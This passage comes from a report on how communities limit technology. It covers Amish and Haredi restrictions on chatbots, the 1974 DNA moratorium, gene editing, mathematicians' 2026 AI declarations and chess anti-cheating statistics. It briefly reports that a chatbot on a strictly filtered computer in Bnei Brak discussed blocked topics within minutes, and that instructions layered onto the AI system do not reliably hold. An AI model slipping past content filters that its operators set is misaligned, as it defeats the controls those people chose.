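Shunning probably does keep some people in the church. There is much less evidence that banning a device does so, and retention is a poor measure of compliance, since a baptised member with a secret mobile phone counts as retained. The population figures also leave out groups that drive cars, so a church that gives up the horse and buggy drops out of the count, as the Beachy Amish did. The same could happen to some of the more progressive factions that Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports in Lancaster County.

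### Chatbots in Holmes County

Most of what is known about Amish use of AI comes from one article by the journalist Erik German, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), which New York Magazine published and the website QOSHE reposted. German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County. Their Old Order church bars smartphones and social media but permits flip phones and filtered internet access. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who helped make those rules, had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed it did not sound like him.

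Most of the reported uses are for business. Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that the men told German they used chatbots for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, said he would have to close the company if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

Lewis Wengerd, aged 21, used AI without a computer by calling 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone and speaking to a synthetic voice. His employer had asked him to research an excavating machine. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story, and an Amish reader commented that she had never heard of the service.

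The existing rules seem to limit when people use AI. John Wengerd, 19, said, "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff." Internet access is almost entirely confined to the workplace, and he has no smartphone at home. But neither Dupré nor Amish America describes a church rule on AI. The limits come from older rules about screens and the internet, which don't cover a chatbot that answers an ordinary phone call. A church that objected to a chatbot's advice, rather than to the screen, would need a new rule, which could be hard to enforce because a call to a chatbot looks much like any other call.

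The evidence is very limited. The users named in these reports belong to one extended family, in a large and relatively progressive settlement, and there appears to be no survey. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a population of about 38,800, that is fewer than 2,000 people. Many Amish have no convenient access to AI, so low use does not show that they are resisting it.

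### Dependence on outsiders and the state

One objection is that the Amish can do without many technologies only because their neighbours use them. They hire people with cars to drive them, and some work in offices where a non-Amish employer provides the computer. Choy notes that parents may ask children who have left the church to run errands by car. If everyone followed the Ordnung, there would be no drivers to hire and no mobile network for the black-box phone.

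This makes the Amish a weaker model for a whole society, but they never aimed to stop anyone else from driving. Buying an occasional ride can be a sensible compromise for a group that wants to protect its own family life. It would be a poor compromise for a group worried about harm to outsiders, because hiring a driver still puts a car on the road.

The Amish also depend on a tolerant government. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted them from state laws requiring children to attend school past 14. They are also exempt from Social Security, the national pension system, and from compulsory government health insurance. These exemptions make it easier for the community to look after its members and educate them in its own way.

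The schooling exemption may also strengthen enforcement. In Wang's (2015) model, compulsory schooling had forced the Amish to admit people whom their own ban on high school would have screened out. Less schooling also makes it harder for members to earn a living if they leave. The state's help is still much weaker than a guild's privileges, since no court will punish an Amish member for buying a car.

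## Haredi rabbis' bans, from the internet to AI

Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews whose rabbis have restricted television, the internet, smartphones and, since 2023, AI. They take their rules from leading rabbis, whereas the rules of an Amish district need the agreement of all its adults. No single body has authority over all Haredim. Hasidic Haredim follow the head of a dynasty such as Gur, Satmar or Skver, while others follow Sephardic rabbis or the heads of "Lithuanian" yeshivas (religious academies). Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, count about 1.45 million Haredim in Israel, or 14% of the population. There are also large communities in New York and New Jersey.

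### The kosher phone and its number

Haredi families that break a ban on technology can lose school places and marriage prospects. In 2022, The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* reported that parents in Israel could not enrol their children in Haredi schools without an approved phone number. A man with an unapproved phone did not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and other families avoided marrying into a household with smartphones. Vigilantes in Jerusalem wrecked shops that sold smartphones and attacked their customers.

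The Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with Israel's three main mobile companies to create an approved "kosher phone", which has no messaging, video or internet. Kosher phones have a reserved range of numbers, so a school secretary or anyone who receives a call can tell from the number whether the phone is approved. This brings p in the compliance condition close to 1 for anyone who gives out an ordinary number. S is very large for parents with children to educate and marry off.

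The committee also decides which numbers a kosher phone can call. It has blocked sex lines, but also welfare agencies and support centres for victims of domestic and sexual violence. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing Army Radio, reported that about half a million Haredim could not reach tens of thousands of numbers, including a suicide prevention hotline. People who agreed to give up the internet may not have agreed to lose access to crisis lines. A mother of eight told The Times of Israel that many women kept a second phone.

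Most Haredim seem to have a kosher phone. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a 2022 opinion piece that is very critical of the committee, puts the share at 84% of adults. This roughly matches the other figures, since half a million users would be 80% of Israel's roughly 625,000 Haredim aged 20 or over. But someone who has an approved phone with a kosher number may also have another phone.

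### The fight over keeping a number

Since 2007, Israeli law has let mobile customers keep their numbers when they switch companies, but further agreements exempted kosher numbers. Haredim who wanted a smartphone therefore had to give up their old number, and everyone who tried to call it would find out they had switched.

In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, ordered the companies to let adults keep a kosher number when they switched to a smartphone. People could then no longer have told from the number whether a phone was kosher. Opponents said that Haredi institutions would no longer be able to supervise their members, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. Hendel considered the system a monopoly outside the law.

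The reform never took effect. The rabbinical committee petitioned the Supreme Court, which suspended the change that summer, and then the government fell. Israel National News reported that Hendel's successor, Shlomo Karhi, announced he would cancel the reform, saying the ministry should not interfere in how people choose to use their phones.

In July 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, wrote the old arrangement into law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Series of controversial laws pass in legislative blitz ahead of summer recess* (2024), officials from the finance and communications ministries and the competition authority had warned that the bill could create a monopoly and raise prices. It passed after the Haredi parties made a deal with the national security minister, who wanted their votes to gain control of a unit that enforces building laws.

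Haredi politicians argue that the law only protects a choice many people have made. JPPI replies that people born into the community have little choice if they want to stay in it. Both arguments have some merit. The state does not fine anyone for owning a smartphone, so it supports the ban less strongly than a monopoly supported a guild. But the law keeps one kind of breach visible, and schools and matchmakers enforce the ban.

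The rabbis might have managed without this help. In 2022 Rabbi Edelstein, a leading Lithuanian rabbi, set up a rival committee. ch10.co.il's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* reported that the committee's technical staff had found ways to protect the service from the reform. The courts and the next minister stopped the reform, so it is unknown whether these methods would have worked.

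Kosher phones depend on telecom policy in other ways. A politician from United Torah Judaism, a Haredi party, demanded that Israel keep its old mobile networks running for basic phones, even if that held back the whole country (*The Media Line's Ultra-Orthodox Party Demands 2G, 3G Infrastructure Remain in Place*). In July 2026 the Knesset required public bodies to send voice messages to people whose phones cannot receive texts, which makes it easier to live without a smartphone.

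### How many people carry a second phone?

The question came up in August 2026, in an Israeli High Court case about radio. Karhi had used emergency powers to extend two Haredi stations' broadcasts to northern Israel, partly because some kosher phones do not receive warnings of attacks. Justice Isaac Amit, the court's president, doubted that the owners of these phones were so cut off. He said that, from what people say, a very significant share of Haredim have two phones, "One kosher phone for show, and one real phone" (The Yeshiva World's *Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026)).

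Shas, a Haredi party that had promoted the kosher phone law, accused Amit of "brazen mockery" (Israel National News, *‘Brazen mockery’: Justice Amit’s ‘two phones’ remark sparks haredi uproar*, 2026). The Haredi commentator Suri Roth said Amit had generalised from a joke. Roth added that many Haredim have a filtered phone just for WhatsApp, so a second phone does not always break the rules.

Amit was repeating hearsay and gave no figure. Some Haredim certainly evade the bans. An estate agent told The Times of Israel in 2022 that he revered his rabbis but could not work without a smartphone. But JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts* put the number of Haredim who miss warnings because they use basic phones in the hundreds of thousands. That would be strong evidence of compliance if none of them also had a smartphone, but the figure may just count basic phones.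 A reader of The Yeshiva World suggested asking the phone companies how many phones of each kind people use in each town.

### From banning the internet to filtering it

Israeli rabbis at first banned the internet completely, then allowed filtered connections on home computers as more people needed them for work. American rabbis also settled for filtering. In May 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear rabbis denounce the internet. *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* quotes the anthropologist Ayala Fader, who said that the original aim was a total ban, but that the rabbis "quickly realized that couldn't be".

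Cahaner and Malach's report, published by the Israel Democracy Institute, tracks internet use among Israelis aged 20 and over:

| Years | Haredim | Other Jews | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% | 70% | 42 |
| 2010–11 | 38% | 76% | 38 |
| 2012–13 | 43% | 78% | 35 |
| 2014–15 | 42% | 83% | 41 |
| 2016–17 | 43% | 88% | 45 |
| 2018–19 | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| 2021–22 | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| 2023–24 | 69% | 94% | 25 |

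Haredi internet use has risen unevenly under the bans. It was flat from 2012 to 2017 while other Jews kept going online, so the gap between the two groups was wider in 2017 than in 2008. Haredi use then rose by 25 percentage points in about five years. The institute attributes much of this rise to the pandemic, according to JNS. Growth has since stopped again, and nearly a third of Haredi adults are still not regular users.

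A separate survey, based on 795 telephone interviews, found that about 80% of Haredim used the internet (Israel Internet Association, *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel*, 2022). Green (2022), in *Survey*, dates the interviews to 2021. The two surveys differ by about 12 points, probably mostly because they counted different things. The association asked about use anywhere in daily life, including on computers at work, in shops that charge for access and at terminals in synagogues. Half of the users had no connection at home. Someone who only checks email at the office could easily count as a user in the association's survey but not as a regular user in the institute's figures.

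The mix of respondents also affects the results, since 84% of Lithuanian Haredim in the association's survey were online, compared with 74% of Sephardim. Both surveys rely on what people told an interviewer, and some who break their rabbi's rules will have denied it, so the true figures could be higher.

### Partial compliance as success

Many communities now allow filtered internet access, so these percentages do not measure disobedience. Keene told Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, that rabbis have to make rules people will follow, because a strict rule that nobody observes does not matter.

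There is some evidence that the filtering rule changes behaviour, although leaders can always claim success if they keep relaxing the rule to match what people already do. In 2020 only 13% of Haredi children and teenagers used the internet, compared with 75% among other Israeli Jews, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online*. Haredi adults used it mainly for email, information and banking, and only half of those online were on social networks. If the rabbis aimed to let parents earn a living while keeping the internet away from their children, they largely succeeded.

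Much of this restraint seems sincere. In the Israel Internet Association's survey, the vast majority of people with a filter did not want any more services unblocked. More than 80% of respondents worried about addiction and wasted time, and 76% about their children's values, but only 34% worried about marriage prospects or school places. In the compliance condition, R may therefore matter more than S. Schools and matchmakers may also have come to tolerate filtered use, which would explain why few people feared sanctions.

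Some rabbis still want a narrower rule. In August 2026, several hundred people attended a rally in Tiberias against the harms of technology. Arutz Sheva (2026), the Hebrew edition of Israel National News, reported that Rabbi Pinchas Erlanger told the rally that even people permitted to use filtered internet for work must not read news or shop online. In the 2020 figures, over a third of Haredi internet users already shopped and paid bills online.

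### The bans on AI

Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, banned AI in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Sixteen members of its rabbinical court signed the edict, which prohibits AI "in every way and form, even via phone". A rabbi's secretary confirmed to Shtetl that the edict was genuine (*Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence*, 2023). Skver schools had expulsion available as a sanction. In 2015, they made parents agree to rules that included filters on mobile phones or risk having their children expelled.

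Within days, Rabbi Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic music producer in Brooklyn, launched a "kosher" chatbot after a friend suggested it might ease the Skver rabbis' concerns.

In June 2023, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis forbade everyone, including children, to use AI chat by telephone, text or computer. They ruled out exceptions for business and added that "there is no way of making this permissible" (Israel365 News, *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI*).

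The next major effort came in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026. Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in New York State, summoned more than a dozen colleagues, including the elders of four Hasidic dynasties. They were alarmed that people could reach a chatbot by dialling an ordinary number from a phone without internet access, as a young Amish man in Holmes County did. Israel National News pointed out that the rabbinical committee in Israel can block such a number on kosher phones, but American rabbis have no equivalent.

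The rabbis proposed a communal fast, during which they would warn people against AI, followed by technical steps such as promoting phones that block AI texting. They had not announced a date when Keene wrote about the fast, and he thought it unclear whether it would happen. Some Haredim mocked the plan online. Byron notes that the outcome did not bind other groups, some of which argued that AI has legitimate uses.

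Gur, one of the largest Hasidic groups in Israel, issued more precise rules in February 2026. Its rabbis forbade any "dialogue" with AI, even for work, and extended the ban to automated customer service. They allowed tools that only produce an output, such as an image, as long as the user cannot hold an open-ended conversation and a Gur supervision centre approves the tool (Israel National News). This distinction makes sense if the worry is where a conversation might lead, because an inspector can check whether a program has a chat box much more easily than what somebody discussed in it.

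In May 2026 the Satmar Rebbe, who heads another large dynasty, gave an emergency address that Satmar institutions around the world broadcast live. He said families used to be able to keep a dangerous device out of the home, but "This time there is no such solution", because even a kosher phone could connect to AI. He ordered anyone who knew of a person with access to AI to report that person to the administration of their institution, and said those who kept silent would bear the sin (Israel National News).

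The people most likely to notice a violation are relatives and close friends. Reporting it would put a child's school place at risk, and they may be as reluctant to do so as some Amish families are to shun their own relatives. There are no figures on how many people have made reports to Satmar schools.

### Why the rabbis object

The early edicts treated a chatbot mainly as a way around internet filters. The Skver rabbis called it an "open internet without any filter", full of heresy.

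The rabbis at Lakewood were more concerned with the technology itself. One told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear will be unable to cope with friction in real life, including in their marriages. Gur's letter similarly describes AI as a convenient friend that many people have become addicted to.

Their other objection concerns religious study, which many Haredi men pursue full time well into adulthood. The rabbis value *ameilut*, the toil of working through a text, so they object to using AI to produce a commentary for the Sabbath meal, even if it is accurate. They also believe that commentary on the Torah has divine character only if it comes from a Jew, who has a soul.

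Better software would not resolve either objection, and it might make a third problem worse. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who rules on questions of Jewish law, told Spiriton (2026) that a chatbot lists every opinion and lets people choose the easiest, whereas he would give one answer. Critics see this as a concern for power. The sociologist Shlomo Fischer argued in 2022, about smartphones, that the rabbis feared losing their authority. Both explanations can be true, since Chuta himself considers obedience to a rabbi essential to Haredi life.

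### What people do with AI

Spiriton's report, which the Israeli news organisation Shomrim published in April 2026, suggests that many Haredim ignore the bans. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Lithuanian community, said that "everyone uses and consults ChatGPT" there. Chuta also believes AI use is widespread, and says two of his daughters use it for graphic design and accounting. A 21-year-old woman who had left a Hasidic community said conversations with a chatbot had helped her prepare.

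Spiriton also describes a test of one computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city, at a centre for people without one at home. The computer had the strictest level of filtering, but within minutes the chatbot was discussing subjects the filter should have blocked, including doubts about religion and enlistment in the army.

The report rests on interviews and this single spot check, so it shows that some people break the rules, but not how many. The people interviewed may not have belonged to groups that had banned AI. David's remark about "everyone" is an impression, and because he has left the community, he is not typical of those who stay.

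The only percentage for AI use among Haredim comes from the United States, where Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University ran an informal survey in 2025. Of the ultra-Orthodox respondents, 94% used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law (NEWSru.co.il (2026), summarising The Times of Israel). The 94% figure is higher than the share of Israeli Haredim who use the internet at all. People who answer an informal survey about AI are probably unusually interested in it, so the figure should not be applied to Haredim in general.

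Nechemia Gottlieb, founder of the Technology Awareness Group, an American organisation that filters devices for Haredim, acknowledged that the group cannot yet control AI effectively. One of its technicians in Brooklyn had been making devices kosher for ten years before a customer asked him to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp.

The compromise that worked for the internet may be harder to repeat with AI. A filter can allow a bank's website and block a news site because someone can inspect both in advance. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, and people can use the same program to draft an invoice or discuss whether God exists. One Israeli company tries to control this by adding its own instructions to the AI system, but the test in Bnei Brak suggests that this is not reliable.

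David said that several friends had removed their stricter filters altogether because the restrictions on AI interfered with their work. If many others do the same, trying to enforce the new AI ban will weaken the older, more successful rule about the internet.

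## Scientists' voluntary moratoria and declarations

No one can order a whole scientific field to stop work the way the Satmar Rebbe can instruct his followers. But in July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain DNA experiments, and no one is known to have gone ahead with them. In 2015 biologists tried to restrain the editing of human embryos, but three years later one researcher ignored them. The declarations about AI that mathematicians issued in 2026 mostly concern credit and openness and do little to limit its use.

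### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. The biochemist Paul Berg was working on it in the early 1970s. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack warned that tumour virus genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Several scientists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to deal with the matter, and its president turned to Berg.

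Berg's committee replied with a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already carry
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

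The committee asked scientists to weigh work with other animal DNA carefully, but not to halt it. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The members acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with little experimental evidence. Time's *Doomsday* compared their appeal to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

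Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". This is weaker evidence than the books of fines at Castellón, because nobody was inspecting laboratories and the library is part of the NIH, which later ran the guidelines. Still, a scientist had little to gain from a secret breach, because the reward for an experiment comes from publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach.

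The pause was also unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do this work, and the leading ones had helped to call the halt. Every recombinant experiment cited in the Berg letter came from a group that included at least one of its signatories, so laboratories that waited had less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. The wait lasted only about seven months, and other research could continue. Most of the laboratories also relied on NIH funding, so defying a request that the NIH might soon adopt would have been risky. In the compliance condition, G was small and both p and S were fairly large.

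Berg later doubted that this could be repeated. He observed in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists attended. Most participants concluded that the research should resume under strict rules.

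The NIH issued those rules in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to two kinds of protection. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

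From then on, scientists who broke the rules risked their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding. Companies, which did not depend on NIH grants, followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Congress debated several bills but passed none. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. The restraint was purely a community norm from July 1974 until the NIH, a funder, took it over, as Berg's committee had asked at the start. The episode shows that scientists can stop for long enough to write rules, but it gives little evidence about whether they could have followed those rules for decades without the NIH.

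Critics object to who attended the meeting and what they discussed. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were best placed to solve, and left out wider questions about the purposes of genetic engineering. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Three of the five organisers had also signed the letter calling for the pause, and reporters were the public's main representatives.

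Some members of the public later insisted on a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a board of ordinary residents studied it. The board recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards, and the city passed an ordinance in 1977. This outcome suggests that a wider debate would not necessarily have ended in a ban.

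The organisers' best defence is that laboratory safety was urgent and a four-day meeting could settle it. A conference that also had to agree on the ethics of altering human beings might have agreed on nothing. The narrow agenda that critics dislike was therefore probably one reason the norm worked.

### He Jiankui and heritable gene editing

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to that person's descendants. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes far easier. In March of that year, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, published a warning in *Science*. They strongly discouraged any attempt to create gene-edited children while scientists and the public discussed the risks. Another group, writing in *Nature*, suggested a voluntary moratorium.

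In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use of germline editing until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus". They said laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy.

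This norm was much vaguer than the one in 1974. It had no end date, and the organisers did not name anyone to decide when its conditions had been met. The position softened in 2017, when a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases, after more research and under strict oversight.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the project largely secret. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none raised the alarm publicly. Peer reporting failed even though the norm was clear enough for people to object in private.

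More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost immediately, and his university dismissed him within two months. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues and found that the group had forged ethics documents. Chinese health regulations had forbidden this use of embryos since 2003 but set no clear penalty. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made it a specific crime.

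The norm seems to have deterred most of the field. Many fertility clinics and laboratories could have tried to produce a gene-edited child, but for at least six years after the announcement nobody else publicly reported the birth of one. Laws also helped, since many countries prohibited the procedure and Congress had barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it.

The norm could not stop He Jiankui, who was willing to work in secret and expected to be admired afterwards. As with recombinant DNA, a scientist could gain fame only by revealing the work, so detection was almost certain, but it came after the girls were born. Sanctions imposed once work is public can deter scientists who care about their careers, but they cannot reverse the harm, which in this case fell on children who had no say.

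In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a formal moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself.

### How often people turn down a useful technology

These two cases may be misleading because they are famous. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) looks more broadly at technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still needed proper study.

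Hardly any of the published examples resemble a community norm. Most are government decisions, often made because of cost, politics or treaty commitments. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and expense. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

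Maas reasonably argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built leave few traces. But a list of examples like Maas's can also overestimate it by counting technologies that were not good enough. For example, Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries may explain it just as well.

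AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition of restraint, limited to cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The DNA pause meets this definition only in part, since the people most exposed to a dangerous bacterium would have been laboratory staff. Declining to edit embryos is a better example, because the main risk is to the child. Most AI norms in this report protect the group's own work or way of life, so they provide little evidence of how a group would behave if the harm fell on outsiders.

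Maas also explains why restraint should be harder with AI. Some abandoned technologies would have needed years of work with no profitable use along the way, some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and others were unpopular with the public. These features are weak or absent in AI. A mathematician can get useful results from a chatbot within an afternoon, and if one company withdraws its model, others will sell a substitute.

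### What the mathematicians asked for in 2026

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the first of the year's major declarations, came out of a 2025 conference at Leiden University. In it, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) tell mathematicians to disclose the automated tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and reserve credit for humans. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and its *Signatories* page listed 4,443 names at one count.

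The declaration comes close to limiting use in only one recommendation, that mathematicians consider which tools fit its values and "whether to use them at all". Each reader can answer that privately, and no answer carries a penalty. The working group did not think its norms were enough by themselves, since the declaration also calls on governments to regulate the AI industry.

The rule on authorship doesn't restrict use either. Suppose a mathematician gives a problem to a chatbot, gets a complete proof, checks it and publishes it under her own name, disclosing the chatbot's role. She has followed the rules on disclosure and authorship, although AI did nearly all the work. If colleagues ignore her disclosure, the authorship rule could even make AI more tempting, because she gets all the credit.

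In November 2026 Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model, Claude, as an author. Anthropic's practice conflicts directly with the declaration. OpenAI doesn't name a machine as an author, but it also leaves out the people who are supposed to take responsibility.

Some mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof may deserve authorship. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, answered them in a blog post, *Quick clarification on authorship*, where he calls the insistence on human authors a political position that does not follow logically from what an author is. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that worrying about attribution risks putting individual credit ahead of progress in the field. But hiring also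 depends on credit, and credit gives someone a reason to answer for mistakes.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a statement that focused more on the companies. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the medallists saw a "severe misalignment" between the companies' goals and those of mathematics. They argued that solving problems matters because it helps people understand, and that the "mass production" of proofs endangers the human culture of the field. They did not propose that mathematicians give up AI.

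*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign and published his reasons. Another critic, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians can work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with very long proofs by humans.

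The statement did not stop the companies. OpenAI released another large batch of results on 6 October, less than four weeks later. Its researchers may care what mathematicians think of them, but the company can publish a proof without the profession's approval.

A more specific protest had a visible effect. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon", at which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged $1 million in computing credits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, thousands of people signed a graduate student's open letter against the event. The organisers began talks with their critics and eventually changed the task to finding new proofs of old results. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the talks were beginning, and shortly afterwards Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. It is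 unclear how far the letter influenced the companies, but it clearly influenced the organisers, who had to live and work alongside people who signed it. They also received about 2,000 applications, so the profession was not united against the original plan.

### How many papers disclose AI

Disclosure is the part of the Leiden Declaration that is easiest to measure. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics that appeared online between 14 and 18 September:

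| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

Sixty-one papers, or 40%, disclosed some use of AI. Another 85 had no statement about AI, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from 42% (61 of 146), if AI was used in all of those, to 100%, if it was used in none. De Bie suspects that actual use is higher than the statements suggest. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship, but more disclosure may just reflect more use.

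Even 42% would be better than some earlier results in other fields. A table in Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* includes a study of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, which estimated that 9–16% involved AI while fewer than 3% reported it. On those figures, at least two thirds of the papers that involved AI did not disclose it.

De Bie also emailed the papers' authors, thanking those who had included a statement and asking the others to add one. These emails resemble Ostrom's mild first sanction, which shows people that somebody is checking. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Some refused to name the model they had used.

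Others want disclosure to be mandatory. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of AI use, and begins the essay with one that lists each task an AI model helped with. The publisher Springer told the editors of one journal that it would make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) sets a standard that is harder to check. It allows researchers to use AI but requires them to understand their work well enough to justify its claims and explain its methods.

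A publisher can reject a paper that has no statement, much as the NIH could refuse a grant, but it will struggle to tell whether a statement is true. A published recombinant DNA experiment showed that the researchers had used the technique, whereas a proof from a chatbot can look the same as one that took a mathematician a year.

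## Competitions that bar computer help

Chess has the longest experience of banning machine help. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess engines (programs that calculate the best moves) now beat every human easily, but tournaments still forbid players to consult them. A chess game leaves a better record than a mathematical proof, because the written score shows every move and a computer can judge how good each one was. Some prizes for stories and video games have introduced similar bans on generative AI, but their judges usually see only the finished work.

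### Rules and searches over the board

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, sets the rules for most serious tournaments. Players may not take advice from anyone or anything during a game, or carry an electronic device in the playing area without permission. A player caught with a phone normally loses the game, even if there is no proof they used it. The arbiter, or referee, may inspect bags and clothing.

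When a FIDE committee proposed personal searches in 2014, it told players that they would have to give up some privacy "to protect their own interests". FIDE appoints a paid fair play officer or panel to each of its official events. Under rules from FIDE (2023), these officials work closely with the chief arbiter but do not take orders from the arbiter.

Competitions can enforce a ban on devices much more easily than a ban on computer advice. In 2019 someone photographed the chess grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in a toilet at a tournament in France. He admitted using it, and FIDE took away his title and banned him for six years.

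Some people in chess think the policing has gone too far. *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* argues that there has been hardly any cheating at FIDE events and that fair play officials now have sweeping powers over arbiters. But there might also be few cases because the searches work.

### How the moves can expose a cheat

If officials find no phone, they can still look at the moves. FIDE uses a system designed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, which *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes. An engine first scores the main candidate moves in each position. If one is far better than the rest, even an average player will probably find it. If several are about equally good, matching the engine's first choice is partly luck. From these gaps and the player's skill, a model fitted to millions of games estimates the chance that an honest player would choose the engine's top move. The system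 then compares the total number of matches with the number expected:

z = (M − E) / √V

Here M is the number of moves that matched the engine's first choice, E is the sum of the estimated chances, and V is the sum of each chance multiplied by one minus itself. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player's matches exceeded the expected number.

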